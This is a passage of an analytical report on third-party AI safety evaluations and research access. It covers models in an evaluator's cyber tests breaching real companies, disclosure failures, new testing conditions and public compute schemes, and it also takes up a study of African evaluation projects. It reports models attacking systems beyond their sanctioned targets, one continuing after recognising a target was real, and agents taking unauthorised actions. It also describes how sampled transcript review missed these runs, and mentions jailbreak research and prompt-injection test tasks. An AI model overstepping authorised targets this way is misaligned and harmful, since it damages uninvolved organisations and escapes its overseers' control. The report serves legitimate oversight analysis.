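| Google | Late July | 18 September | Three |

The table adds up to eight organisations, but the true number may be lower because models from more than one developer attacked the site with the matching name. Meta described its incident as a "misconfiguration", according to Digital Trends' *Meta confirms its AI hacked another company’s system*. Google said its model caused no damage and stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies (Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026)).

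Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that because the incidents shared a cause, they reflect a problem with managing a supplier, not four developers losing control of their models. The shared cause explains how the models reached real systems, but not everything they did there. One of Anthropic's models carried on attacking after recognising that its target was real, while another stopped. Anthropic later acknowledged both the operational failure and two faults in the models, which interpreted evidence in ways that suited them and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

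Irregular wrote that the public disclosures all came from a single evaluation scenario and were "not materially separate incidents". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, which describes a different fictional scenario for each of its three incidents. According to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that several incidents can share a cause without being one incident. The distinction matters in practice because a better check on company names would have prevented only some of the attacks, while a reliable block on internet access should have prevented all of them.

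### Why nobody noticed sooner

Irregular's client found the fault, although Irregular ran the environment. Anthropic dates its earliest incidents to April, so these went unnoticed for about three months.

Part of the reason is that the incidents were rare. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after the model had taken hundreds of steps. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests. A random 1 per cent sample of its 141,006 runs would have had only about a 6 per cent chance of including any of the six bad ones. Ordinary monitoring software doesn't help much either, because it flags anything that resembles hacking, which the model is supposed to do in these tests.

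Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, also blamed time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. A turnaround of two or three days leaves little time to verify a complicated network before thousands of runs begin. Developers share responsibility for that pressure, since they set their own release dates. But Lahav said the fix was straightforward and took less than a day, which suggests a basic check would have caught the fault even on a tight schedule.

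A shared supplier can pass on warnings as well as faults. Anthropic alerted Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular alerted OpenAI two days later. OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn of a similar fault at an unrelated supplier.

The four developers would still be safer with several suppliers, because separate companies are less likely to make the same mistake for everyone at once. Developers that share a supplier also lose the same capacity at the same time. After the incidents, Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests, according to Semafor's source, and didn't plan to restore it until it had a new way to contain them. That made the tests safer but less realistic for every client, because real attackers use the internet.

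### The pauses and the new conditions

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. Its internal tests resumed after a brief pause, but external tests of unreleased models stopped for "several weeks". Reuters reported that the external tests were running again by 31 August. OpenAI's tests with Irregular also stopped. OpenAI (2026) promised to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, internet access, monitoring and incident reporting.

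Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) includes these:

- Keep the environment off the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Under close human supervision, have the model look for weaknesses in the environment before the real test begins.
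- Confirm that the task is possible, because a model that can't reach its target may look for another one.
- Tell the model which targets and actions are allowed, phrased as instructions.
- Monitor each run continuously and end it if the model goes outside those limits.

Continuous monitoring costs much more than the fourth practice, which is nearly free. In the hypothetical test with a thousand attempts, the model reads $20,000 worth of tokens. If a second model read the same material once, at the same price and without discounts, the total token bill would rise from $30,000 to $50,000. A cheaper monitor would reduce this increase, but someone would still have to investigate its alarms.

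Irregular can probably afford this, since it has investors and can try to raise its fees. A university team or small nonprofit may have no investors and be unable to raise its fees. Unless developers pay for the extra work, the new conditions could leave them with even fewer suppliers. Developers could avoid that by sharing a tested environment and monitor with small evaluators for free, though a fault in the shared software could again affect everyone using it.

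Better contracts would also help. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on the incidents, notes that testing contracts usually cover a single engagement. If the evaluator discovers months later that a machine was set up wrongly, the client may have no way to learn whether its tests ran on that machine. The commentary proposes that every evaluation leave a record of the configuration it used. Irregular has said it will document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers. Doing so earlier might have exposed the original misunderstanding about internet access.

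It is unclear what Irregular's contracts said about liability, or whether anyone has compensated the organisations that the models attacked. Those organisations hadn't agreed to take part in a safety test, and the two that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions. The developers and Irregular paid for their own investigations, but the victims also had to repair their systems. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that neither Irregular nor the developers would say whether any victims were considering legal action.

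### What the public learned from a paid evaluator

Irregular told its clients about the fault within days but told the public much less. On 7 August, Martin reported that the company had declined to say whether the fault affected any clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It had also affected Google, which Irregular had already informed. Later that month, Irregular published its own account, which it said it had timed to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Google didn't confirm its incidents until 18 September, so Irregular apparently hadn't counted Google as a relevant customer.

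Google's reason for not disclosing the incidents was that its model had ultimately stopped (Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*). Irregular would have risked offending an important client by naming Google, and confidentiality may also have prevented it from doing so. People outside the four companies did not learn that a fourth developer was involved until about seven weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

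The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar accident in July, so public funding doesn't guarantee safe testing. It had deliberately given models internet access, and agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took 19 unauthorised actions across 122 runs. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluation work around the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Within about a week of discovering the problem, it published a report with the model names, the number of incidents and the detection times, whereas Irregular's account has no total and no dates that would let an outsider check it.

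This difference is weak evidence, from only two cases, that evaluators who depend on repeat business avoid offending their clients. There is no public evidence that Irregular, Faculty or Vals AI has softened a result for a client, but this is only mildly reassuring because clients can keep many results private.

The main argument for paid evaluators is that they can expand quickly. Irregular and Vals AI together raised $120 million in under a year, while METR, despite its own recent fundraising, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Even with far more donations, nonprofits would struggle to run thousands of simulations for every major developer at two or three days' notice.

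Paid evaluators are a sensible choice when a developer wants to find weaknesses privately and fix them before release. The developer benefits from learning about problems early, so it has little reason to punish the evaluator for reporting them. Paid evaluators are less suitable when the developer wants to use the result to reassure the public, because a favorable result is then more useful to it than an accurate one.

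Developers could reduce the problem without changing who pays. A contract could let the evaluator report, without asking the client, any incident that harms an outside organisation, including the number of victims and the model involved. The report needn't reveal trade secrets or how the attack worked. Irregular could have named Google in August under such a clause.

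## Public supercomputers and free credits for outside researchers

Commercial evaluators can charge their clients for compute. Most academics and independent researchers who study AI safety have no client and no government post, so they depend on public supercomputers, grants and free API credits.

| Scheme | Who pays | Award and duration | Who can apply | Is AI safety a named priority? | Publication or reporting terms |
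|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Research Resource | UK government | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours; 6 or 12 months | UK researchers and developers with an organisation behind them | No | In the award letter |
| US National AI Research Resource | Federal agencies; companies give credits and services | No fixed maximum; typically 12 months | US researchers and educators | Yes | Usage reported to the scheme |
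| CalCompute | California, if it funds the scheme | Not decided | Not decided | Yes, in its stated purpose | Not decided |
| Center for AI Safety cluster | The Center, a nonprofit | A share of 256 GPUs, by project | New outside users need a Schmidt Sciences grant | Yes, exclusively | Acknowledgement requested |
| AI Safety Fund | Four developers and several donors | About $450,000 on average in the latest round | Organisations answering its calls | Yes, exclusively | None stated |
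| OpenAI researcher credits | OpenAI | Up to $1,000; 12 months | Researchers at institutions and nonprofits | Yes, with social effects | OpenAI's sharing and publication policy |
| Anthropic researcher credits | Anthropic | Usually $1,000; no expiry stated | Safety and alignment researchers | Yes, exclusively | None stated |
| Microsoft cloud credits for science | Microsoft | Up to $3.5 million in total | Research teams, through the US scheme | No | None stated |

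### Britain's supercomputers

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) allocates time on the AI Research Resource through competitive calls. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* describes one, the Innovator route, which offered awards of 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours over six months. The largest award equals about 34 GPUs running continuously for that period, and would cost $300,000 at a hypothetical rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The call had about 2 million GPU-hours in total, enough for 13 awards of the maximum size.

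A larger route called AI Open Access has since taken over the Innovator route's subject area and was accepting applications in June 2026. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity: AI open access* offers up to 1.4 million GPU-hours, or about 160 GPUs for a year. Its priorities are fusion, materials, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery. An earlier call, UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity: AI for Science*, set aside 8 million GPU-hours for much the same priorities.

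AI safety doesn't appear on either list. A safety researcher could apply under AI for scientific discovery, which includes new algorithms and software tools, but UKRI scores applications partly on how well they fit the priorities. Applicants to AI Open Access also review one another's proposals, so a fusion physicist could judge a proposal to study deception in language models.

The award does not include money for salaries. Project leads need a contract or a close relationship with an organisation, and academic leads must be lecturers or the equivalent, which rules out many independent researchers and doctoral students. The government can pause a project's access to make room for urgent national work, though it promises as much notice as possible.

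Start-ups compete for the same machines. Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months, requesting over 67 million GPU-hours. Isambard-AI would need about 17 months at full capacity to supply that much. Start-ups have an incentive to ask for more than they need, so the total overstates real demand, but the government still responded by doubling the compute available to them. The fund's summary of the start-ups' work covers cybersecurity and drug discovery but not AI safety.

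### What researchers can do with 34 GPUs

An award of this size is very useful for interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its answers. This research requires the model's weights but rarely thousands of GPUs. Researchers can also fine-tune an open-weight model to behave badly and then test whether a detection method catches it.

Users of the Center for AI Safety's cluster have published a range of safety research. One team showed that a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning could make Meta's Llama 2 refuse fewer than 1 per cent of harmful instructions. Another built a lie detector that asks a model unrelated follow-up questions after a suspected lie. A third developed an automated attack on open-weight models and found that it also bypassed the safeguards of GPT-4 and other closed models, so research on open models can sometimes expose a fault in models that the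 researchers cannot download.

Memory limits how large a model researchers can study. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take up 1,000 gigabytes. The Center's GPUs hold 80 gigabytes each, so loading the model would take 13 of them. Training all of its weights by the usual method needs roughly 16 bytes per parameter, or 200 GPUs. Researchers can use less memory by training only a small set of added weights, but that may not reveal everything full training would.

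An allocation of GPU-hours doesn't include access to closed models, or money for biologists, human baselines or the volunteers in an uplift study. A result from an open-weight model may not hold for a more capable closed model with different safety training, and researchers need API access to check.

### The American scheme and California's plan

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024 and has supported over 800 projects, according to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which runs it. Safety is a stated priority, unlike in the British calls, and Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* lists "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy" among the focus areas. The first call, described in NAIRR Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions*, sought ways to make models resist attacks and meet safety guarantees.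 ExecutiveGov's *NSF, DOE Announce Selection of 35 National AI Research Resource Pilot Projects* reported that the first 35 projects included work on the safety and security of language models.

The NAIRR Pilot offers researchers API credits for OpenAI and Anthropic models as well as GPUs, according to UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*. A start-up award lasts up to three months, and applications take about two weeks to review. A research award typically lasts 12 months. NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives no upper limit on requests. Researchers who don't use their allocation promptly may lose some of it, according to Granted AI, a grants database.

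Companies supply much of this compute and can withdraw it. A list in a NAIRR Pilot presentation marks the Nvidia, Amazon and Google clouds as "On Pause" without giving a reason. Washington University's *Advancing AI Research with NAIRR and Microsoft Azure Credits* reports that Microsoft committed $20 million in cloud credits. Part of Microsoft's offer, worth up to $3.5 million, went to scientific problems such as drug discovery, according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*. Microsoft has closed that call for projects.

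The NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026 but is becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure (GovExec 2026). In September, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center (Bruch 2026). Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* says the award can't pay for research or new machines, so it makes the scheme more durable but adds no GPUs. Senators reintroduced a bill this year to establish NAIRR in law, according to MeriTalk. Until Congress passes such a law, NAIRR's future will depend on NSF's priorities and budget.

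CalCompute, California's planned public cloud, is not yet available to researchers. The California Legislature's *CA SB53*, the state's 2025 law on advanced AI, calls for a consortium to design a cluster for AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The consortium's report, due by 1 January 2027, must cover costs, possible funding sources and rules for who may use the cluster. According to an analysis for the Legislature, the consortium cannot start until the state appropriates money. The state's register of reports, State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, showed nothing filed as of August 2026.

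### How much public compute goes to safety

None of these public schemes appears to publish what share of its compute goes to safety research, and Britain hasn't said how much compute its AI Security Institute gets.

The nearest available figure is for grants. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* examined a random sample of NSF grants from 2018 to 2022 and estimated that 10 to 15 per cent of the agency's AI funding went to trustworthy AI. Robustness received about 6 per cent and interpretability about 2 per cent. The rest of the trustworthy AI funding went to privacy and fairness, research that matters but does little to show whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

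If NAIRR's 800 projects followed the same pattern, 80 to 120 would concern trustworthy AI and about 16 would concern interpretability. This is a guess, because the figures are old and projects use very different amounts of compute. The agencies could replace this guess with a measured figure with almost no effort, since they already collect project descriptions and record GPU use.

### A cluster and a fund for safety research

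The Center for AI Safety's cluster can supply about 2.2 million GPU-hours a year, slightly more than the entire Innovator call, though its GPUs are older than Isambard-AI's. Users may work only on pre-approved safety projects, and the center's *New Project Approval Form* states that they can lose access if they work on anything else. Large jobs get lower priority, and users may be unable to reserve GPUs just before conference deadlines.

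The Center for AI Safety's compute cluster accepts new outside applicants only if they already have an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, so that philanthropy's grant decisions determine who can apply. The cluster runs on Oracle's cloud, which means the Center doesn't own all the infrastructure, according to its *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*.

The AI Safety Fund gives researchers money, which they can spend on staff and experts as well as compute. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in 2023 with donors including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, who also support METR. Its second round gave more than $5 million to 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The recipients included Apollo Research, SecureBio and Faculty, which have all since had arrangements to assess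 models from at least one of the fund's backers.

The fund asked for those proposals in late 2024 and announced the winners in December 2025. Some of them may have heard earlier, but a year is a long wait when the models under study can become obsolete in a few months.

The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, managed the fund until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the same four developers, then took over. This removed a useful separation between the companies and the researchers they pay to study their products. The fund is now running down. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* says the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems, and gives no plan to replenish the fund.

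### What $1,000 of credits buys

OpenAI and Anthropic each run a credit programme for outside safety researchers, and both programmes were still operating in 2026. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 for work on subjects such as alignment, interpretability and misuse. The credits expire after 12 months and can't be extended. Researchers who need more must apply again, and those who move to another university can't take their credits with them, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*.

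OpenAI reviews applications only four times a year, and the credits take another four to six weeks to arrive. Someone who just misses the March review could wait until July or August, by which time OpenAI may have released a new model. Anthropic decides on applications every month. It usually gives $1,000 in credits, receives thousands of applications a month, and doesn't explain rejections, according to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026).

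In the worked example of an AI agent test, each attempt costs $30, so $1,000 pays for 33 of the planned thousand attempts, enough to try three tasks about ten times each. Short questions cost much less, and a student testing whether a model flatters its users might never spend the full $1,000. By comparison, the thief who stole from METR used $600,000 in three weeks.

Both companies give far more through other programmes. TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* reported that in September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access for cyber defenders over about six months. The same sum would pay for a million researcher awards. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) describes a scheme for scientists and mathematicians that runs through 2027. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) announced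 partnerships with 20 organisations, in a programme that has supported hundreds of projects.

Defending water systems and curing diseases are good uses of AI that also bring the companies customers and favourable publicity. Safety research can produce unwelcome findings, which might help explain the difference in scale, but so might the larger number of scientists and defenders. The companies have not explained how they divide their credits.

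The safety programmes cover only publicly available models. Anthropic reserves unreleased models for a few testing partners and doesn't offer fine-tuning through its own API. Credit recipients therefore get black-box access to public models.

### Account bans and the safe harbour proposal

A researcher who tests whether a model will help with a crime has to ask it for that help, and the developer's monitoring software may flag the account. Neither company exempts recipients of researcher credits from its usage rules. OpenAI tells suspended researchers to appeal if they think it made a mistake, which is little help to those who broke the rules on purpose to test the model.

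Anthropic can exempt researchers who already work closely with one of its employees, if the employee gets internal approval. It also runs a bounty programme for people who find jailbreaks. A researcher without a contact at the company must either fit the bounty programme or risk a ban. A ban would do much more damage than losing $1,000, because the researcher might then be unable to study the company's models even if someone else paid.

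In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises to people who test their models in good faith and disclose faults responsibly. A legal safe harbour would protect these researchers from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbour would protect them from losing their accounts. Researchers need both because a company that has promised not to sue can still close their accounts.

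One objection is that criminals would also claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested having trusted outside bodies, such as universities, vet people in advance, or giving suspended researchers a proper appeal. Outside vetting would prevent the developer from choosing the researchers, but it could again exclude researchers without an institution. A good appeals process would help them more, but only after a ban had interrupted their work.

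Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have made a similar promise to the evaluators they select for testing after release. Extending it to everyone in the credit programmes would add very little burden for developers. Developers would still need to watch for real misuse, and tests involving dangerous biology might justify stricter vetting than tests for political bias.

### Whether dependence changes the research

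Suppliers clearly influence which projects go ahead. The Center for AI Safety approves its users' topics, UKRI favours science, and Anthropic gives credits for subjects it considers high priority. But an applicant who fails to get credits may do the same study with other funding. Showing that dependence on suppliers changes what researchers study would require finding out which projects they altered or abandoned, and no study of these schemes appears to have done this.

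There is also little evidence on publication. Longpre and colleagues reported that some researchers feared suspension or legal action if they tested models or released their findings. These accounts from people in the field don't establish how often fear has stopped a paper. The attack on GPT-4 shows that researchers with free compute do publish embarrassing results, but those researchers used a nonprofit's cluster, so the case reveals little about people who rely on OpenAI's credits.

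Developers could provide better evidence by publishing how many researchers apply for credits, what subjects they propose, how many receive credits, and how many later lose their accounts. If applicants who proposed to attack safeguards were rejected or banned much more often than others, that would be a reason to have someone else choose the recipients.

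## Joint tests by national institutes and twelve African projects

A supplier can give an evaluator credits, computing time or a place in a joint test and still keep most of the control. In their November 2026 study, Adan and colleagues looked for this pattern in public documents on twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by national AI institutes. For each project and test, they recorded who had authority over the evaluation's design and who had authority over the infrastructure it ran on.

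### How the study chose and coded its cases

The search for African projects covered the period from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to December 2025 and produced over 200 candidate sources. The team assessed 47 in detail and included 12 projects. Each project had to evaluate something identifiable, concern African languages, institutions, users or settings, and have enough public documentation for the team to code it. Two of the twelve, a Kenyan critique of a medical benchmark and a review of AI in African universities, ran no models.

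Three researchers coded every project separately, then discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus. They don't report how often they disagreed at first, so readers can't tell how difficult the judgements were.

The researchers made one record for each institute in each joint test. Ten institutes and three tests would give 30 records, but the United States did not take part in the last test, so there are 29. In seven of these, the institute's role is unknown because the report on the earliest test names only the three institutes that led it. The two datasets overlap because Kenya's participation in two of the joint tests counts as two of the twelve African projects.

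### What each institute did in the joint tests

The institutes belong to a network set up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

| Joint test | Subject | Leaders | Others that ran models | Kenya's role | Canada's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Maths, reading and general knowledge | Singapore, UK, US | None recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded |
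| February 2025 | Safeguards in ten languages; cyber tasks | Singapore, Japan, UK | Australia | Judged and analysed Kiswahili answers | Translated, judged and analysed Cantonese and Farsi |
| July 2025 | AI agents: fraud, data leaks and cyber tasks | Singapore, UK | Australia, EU, France, South Korea | Wrote ten fraud tasks; worked on Kiswahili and cyber results | Worked on Farsi and cyber results |

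In the November 2024 pilot, the three leaders each ran Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. On school maths problems, Singapore scored the model at 89.9 per cent and the United States at 96.4. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the institutes compared their code and logs and traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer and how much they allowed the model to write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2. An institute that had received only Singapore's results would have had no second score to check them against.

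The February 2025 test covered two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that members translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Singapore ran the models in all ten languages on Moonshot, its testing software, and wrote the guide that human annotators followed when judging the answers. Australia and Japan repeated the test in Mandarin and Japanese.

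The UK ran the cyber tests, including 130,000 attempts on a benchmark that France developed, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The network's members then examined the records of what the model had done.

Shared test questions can rest on assumptions that are false in a particular country. One prompt assumed that T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was still under copyright, but Canadian staff pointed out that it had expired in Canada in 2016. They advised the network to account for local law and culture in later tests.

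Kenya contributed more to the design of the July 2025 test. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each language, which AI agents attempted with simulated tools. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were harmless but led the agent to a file containing a malicious instruction. Kenya wrote ten tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and the tools the agents would need for them. Singapore ran these tasks with the rest. They made up about 6 per cent of the total, so the risks Kenya chose had little effect on the overall scores.

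The UK led the cyber part of the July test. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the EU AI Office, the UK and Australia ran it. The Office ran tests that others had designed, the reverse of Kenya's position.

### Why Kenya and Canada ran no models

Adan and colleagues found that the leading institutes ran the models in every joint test. The original reports support this, with one possible exception. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists Japan as a third leader of the July test, but no report records Japan running a model in that test. The test report lists only Singapore and the UK as leaders, and it is probably the better source because it sets out the division of work in detail.

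No report records Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three tests. Canada is much richer than Kenya, so national income can't be the whole explanation. Both may have chosen to work on languages while others ran the models. The reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than the other participants'.

Hardware was probably not the obstacle in the February language test. Gemma 2's 27 billion parameters take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU. Each language had up to 699 prompts. If the GPU generated 20 tokens a second and each answer contained 500 tokens, it would finish the Kiswahili answers in about five hours, which would cost about $10 at a hypothetical $2 per GPU-hour.

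The July cyber test needed much more compute. It had 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, so the basic run could use almost 3 billion tokens per model.

Kenya also had more freedom to repeat the February test than Adan and colleagues suggest. They found no documented right for Kenya to do so, but both models are open-weight, and Vij and colleagues say the prompts and scoring measures are publicly available through Moonshot. A Kenyan team with a suitable machine could therefore run the test again. Kenya probably had much less influence over the original test, because Singapore built the scoring tools and led the analysis.

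France's work on the July test shows how useful it can be for an institute to run models itself. Singapore used judge models for scoring, and the judges' instructions asked them to identify the type of risk in each task, although the organisers already knew it. France wrote instructions without this step and tried them in a complete run on a model it hosted. Australia, France, Kenya and South Korea all contributed substantially to the test's design without leading it, and of these four, only Kenya has no recorded model run.

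### Unreliable scoring in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili

In the July test, the two judge models disagreed with human annotators most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Seah and colleagues report that, across all languages, the better judge disagreed with the annotators on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. In one task, a user asked the agent to transfer money from stolen accounts to a personal account, and the judges classified the request as harmless.

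The exact rates are less certain than the general pattern. Seah and colleagues' section on Hindi puts the weaker judge's disagreement rate at 44 per cent for fraud and 52 per cent for data leaks, and any average of those would exceed the reported maximum of 41 per cent. The Hindi section may count disagreements about how an agent failed as well as whether it failed, but the report doesn't explain the discrepancy.

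Adan and colleagues observe that the scoring tools performed worst in the languages of the participants with the least control over those tools. This fits the July results for Kiswahili, but fits the other evidence less well. India isn't a member of the network, so no participant represented the main country where people speak Telugu and Hindi. In the February test, disagreement was highest for Japanese, at 18.9 per cent, even though Japan helped to lead the test and ran models itself. Kiswahili was not among the six languages above 5 per cent. The two tests used different tasks, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but control didn't guarantee reliable scoring.

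A simpler explanation for the errors in July is that the weaker judge's developer claimed support only for English. Adan and colleagues don't claim that the division of authority caused the errors, and their case is stronger on how to correct them. In its section of the July report, Kenya recommends employing more annotators fluent in Kiswahili and fine-tuning judge models for the language. To fine-tune a judge itself, Kenya would need a model it could alter and some GPUs. It would also need the organisers' agreement to use the new judge in a joint test.

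### African projects with different suppliers

The other African projects varied more in how they obtained resources. Adan and colleagues rated the independence of each project that ran an evaluation with an African evaluator as none, minimal, partial or high.

| Project | What it studied | Main resources | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunbird AI, Uganda | Speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu | Hewlett Foundation grant | High |
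| SAfriSenti, South Africa | Positive and negative opinions in tweets, in five languages | University computers, paid cloud services, volunteers | High |
| Lelapa AI, South Africa | Its own small language model, InkubaLM | Free Microsoft cloud credits | Partial |
| Uhura | Science questions and truthfulness in six languages | Free OpenAI credits | Partial |
| AfroBench | 15 kinds of task across 64 languages | Google and OpenAI credits | Partial |
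| IrokoBench | Reasoning, maths and knowledge in 17 languages | Five short-term sources | Partial |

Sunbird used about 20 GPU-hours to study how much recorded speech a recognition system needs. At $2 an hour, that is about $40 of compute. The work also needed 270 hours of carefully selected training audio and people who understood the languages, which would be much harder to obtain than the compute.

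The SAfriSenti team had no dedicated funding. It collected more than 115,000 tweets and relied on volunteer native speakers to label them. No outside funder restricted the work, but the project could grow only as fast as it found volunteers.

IrokoBench drew on a dataset fund, Oracle computing credits, OpenAI's researcher programme, a Google academic programme and a grant from Cohere For AI. Having five suppliers meant five sets of terms and dates, and it wasn't necessarily safer than having one. If the project needed a particular supplier for access to that supplier's models, the other four couldn't replace it.

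AfroBench covered far more languages with credits from two companies. It adapted many tasks from English, so a low score may partly reflect a poor adaptation. The team also made a smaller version that costs less to run, which could help keep the benchmark in use after the original credits ran out.

A Spanish-led study of pregnancy ultrasound used scans from a total of 120 patients at hospitals in Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Malawi and Uganda. Researchers in Spain designed the study, trained the model and analysed the results on a single consumer-grade GPU. Ten co-authors from African institutions were credited with collecting images, but none had a recorded role in the design or analysis. Adan and colleagues suggest that the African sites lacked a combination of expertise, institutional capacity and authority, which more hardware would not have supplied.

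### Whether control of compute explains independence

The study's main finding is that projects with design authority but no infrastructure authority never had more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that they have too few cases for a statistical result.

They also concede that their definitions are partly circular, which is a bigger problem. The study calls independence partial if a project controls its design and publication but relies on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw. For a high rating, the project must also control execution. A project that designed its test but depended on a supplier's compute therefore couldn't get a high rating, whatever happened in practice and however many projects were studied.

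The comparison also depends on very few groups. Only Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench combined African-led design with external infrastructure for running models, and all three came from Masakhane, an African research community. Their similar ratings could partly reflect how that community finds resources.

A project's rating also depends on which models it used. Sunbird and SAfriSenti worked with models they could train or adapt themselves, while Uhura tested two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude. An American university that tested GPT-4o on free credits would also rate as partial under the same coding rules. Neither of the highly rated projects tested for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards, so they aren't evidence that an African team could run an independent safety evaluation of a leading closed model.

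To test the link properly, researchers would need to define independence without mentioning infrastructure. They could ask whether suppliers rejected particular topics, whether teams dropped or delayed unwelcome findings, and whether evaluations stopped when credits ended. The documents record no interference with the three Masakhane projects, which all published independently, but they can't show studies that nobody attempted. Adan and colleagues plan to interview African evaluators and participants in the joint tests, which could help answer these questions.

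The evidence is better on whether projects can continue. None of the five capability-benchmarking projects, including Sunbird and SAfriSenti, reported having more compute than its current work requires. Even a highly independent project could therefore be unable to test the next generation of models.

### The network since its new name

In late 2025, the institutes renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The UK became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says the network has refocused on the science behind evaluations.

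The American institute, CAISI, hosted a meeting of members, companies and technical organisations in San Diego in December 2025. In February 2026 the network published a list of agreed practices and open questions on automated evaluation. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says CAISI takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. These aims needn't conflict with good measurement, but other members may not want a shared standard to serve American foreign policy.

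In July, the network followed the list with a longer guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which includes advice on how to set an evaluation's objectives and choose tests. Adan and colleagues found no new joint test by October 2026.

Shared guidance could prevent mistakes like the one in Singapore's original maths score, but it doesn't give any member computing time or the right to decide what a joint test measures. Kenya's part in the network's discussions is also hard to judge. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources doesn't list Kenya among the members represented at the July 2025 meeting, for which the network published its agent test, but the list may be incomplete.

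### What lasting compute would require

Adan and colleagues want every participant in a joint test to lead at least one category of harm, including its scoring, and to receive model access and compute directly. They also want participants to be free to publish separately and to keep using the data and tools they helped build. According to the study, Kenya's institute already has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented compute of its own.

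A useful amount of compute need not be expensive. Eight 80-gigabyte GPUs running continuously for three years would supply about 210,000 GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, they would cost roughly $420,000, or $140,000 a year, which is well below METR's highest salary in 2024. Their combined 640 gigabytes of memory is enough to run Llama 3.1 405B at one byte per parameter. Kenya would also need engineers, annotators and enough money to cover exchange-rate changes, since cloud companies charge in dollars.

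Another member could lend the computing time instead. Running eight GPUs for a year would take only about 0.15 per cent of the annual capacity of Britain's Isambard-AI. For Kenya to control that time, the agreement would have to guarantee the hours for the full period, let Kenya choose its tests without approval, and prevent Britain from withdrawing the hours because it disliked a result. The two countries would also need to negotiate any renewal well before the agreement ended, or Kenya would have to plan for the possibility of losing access.

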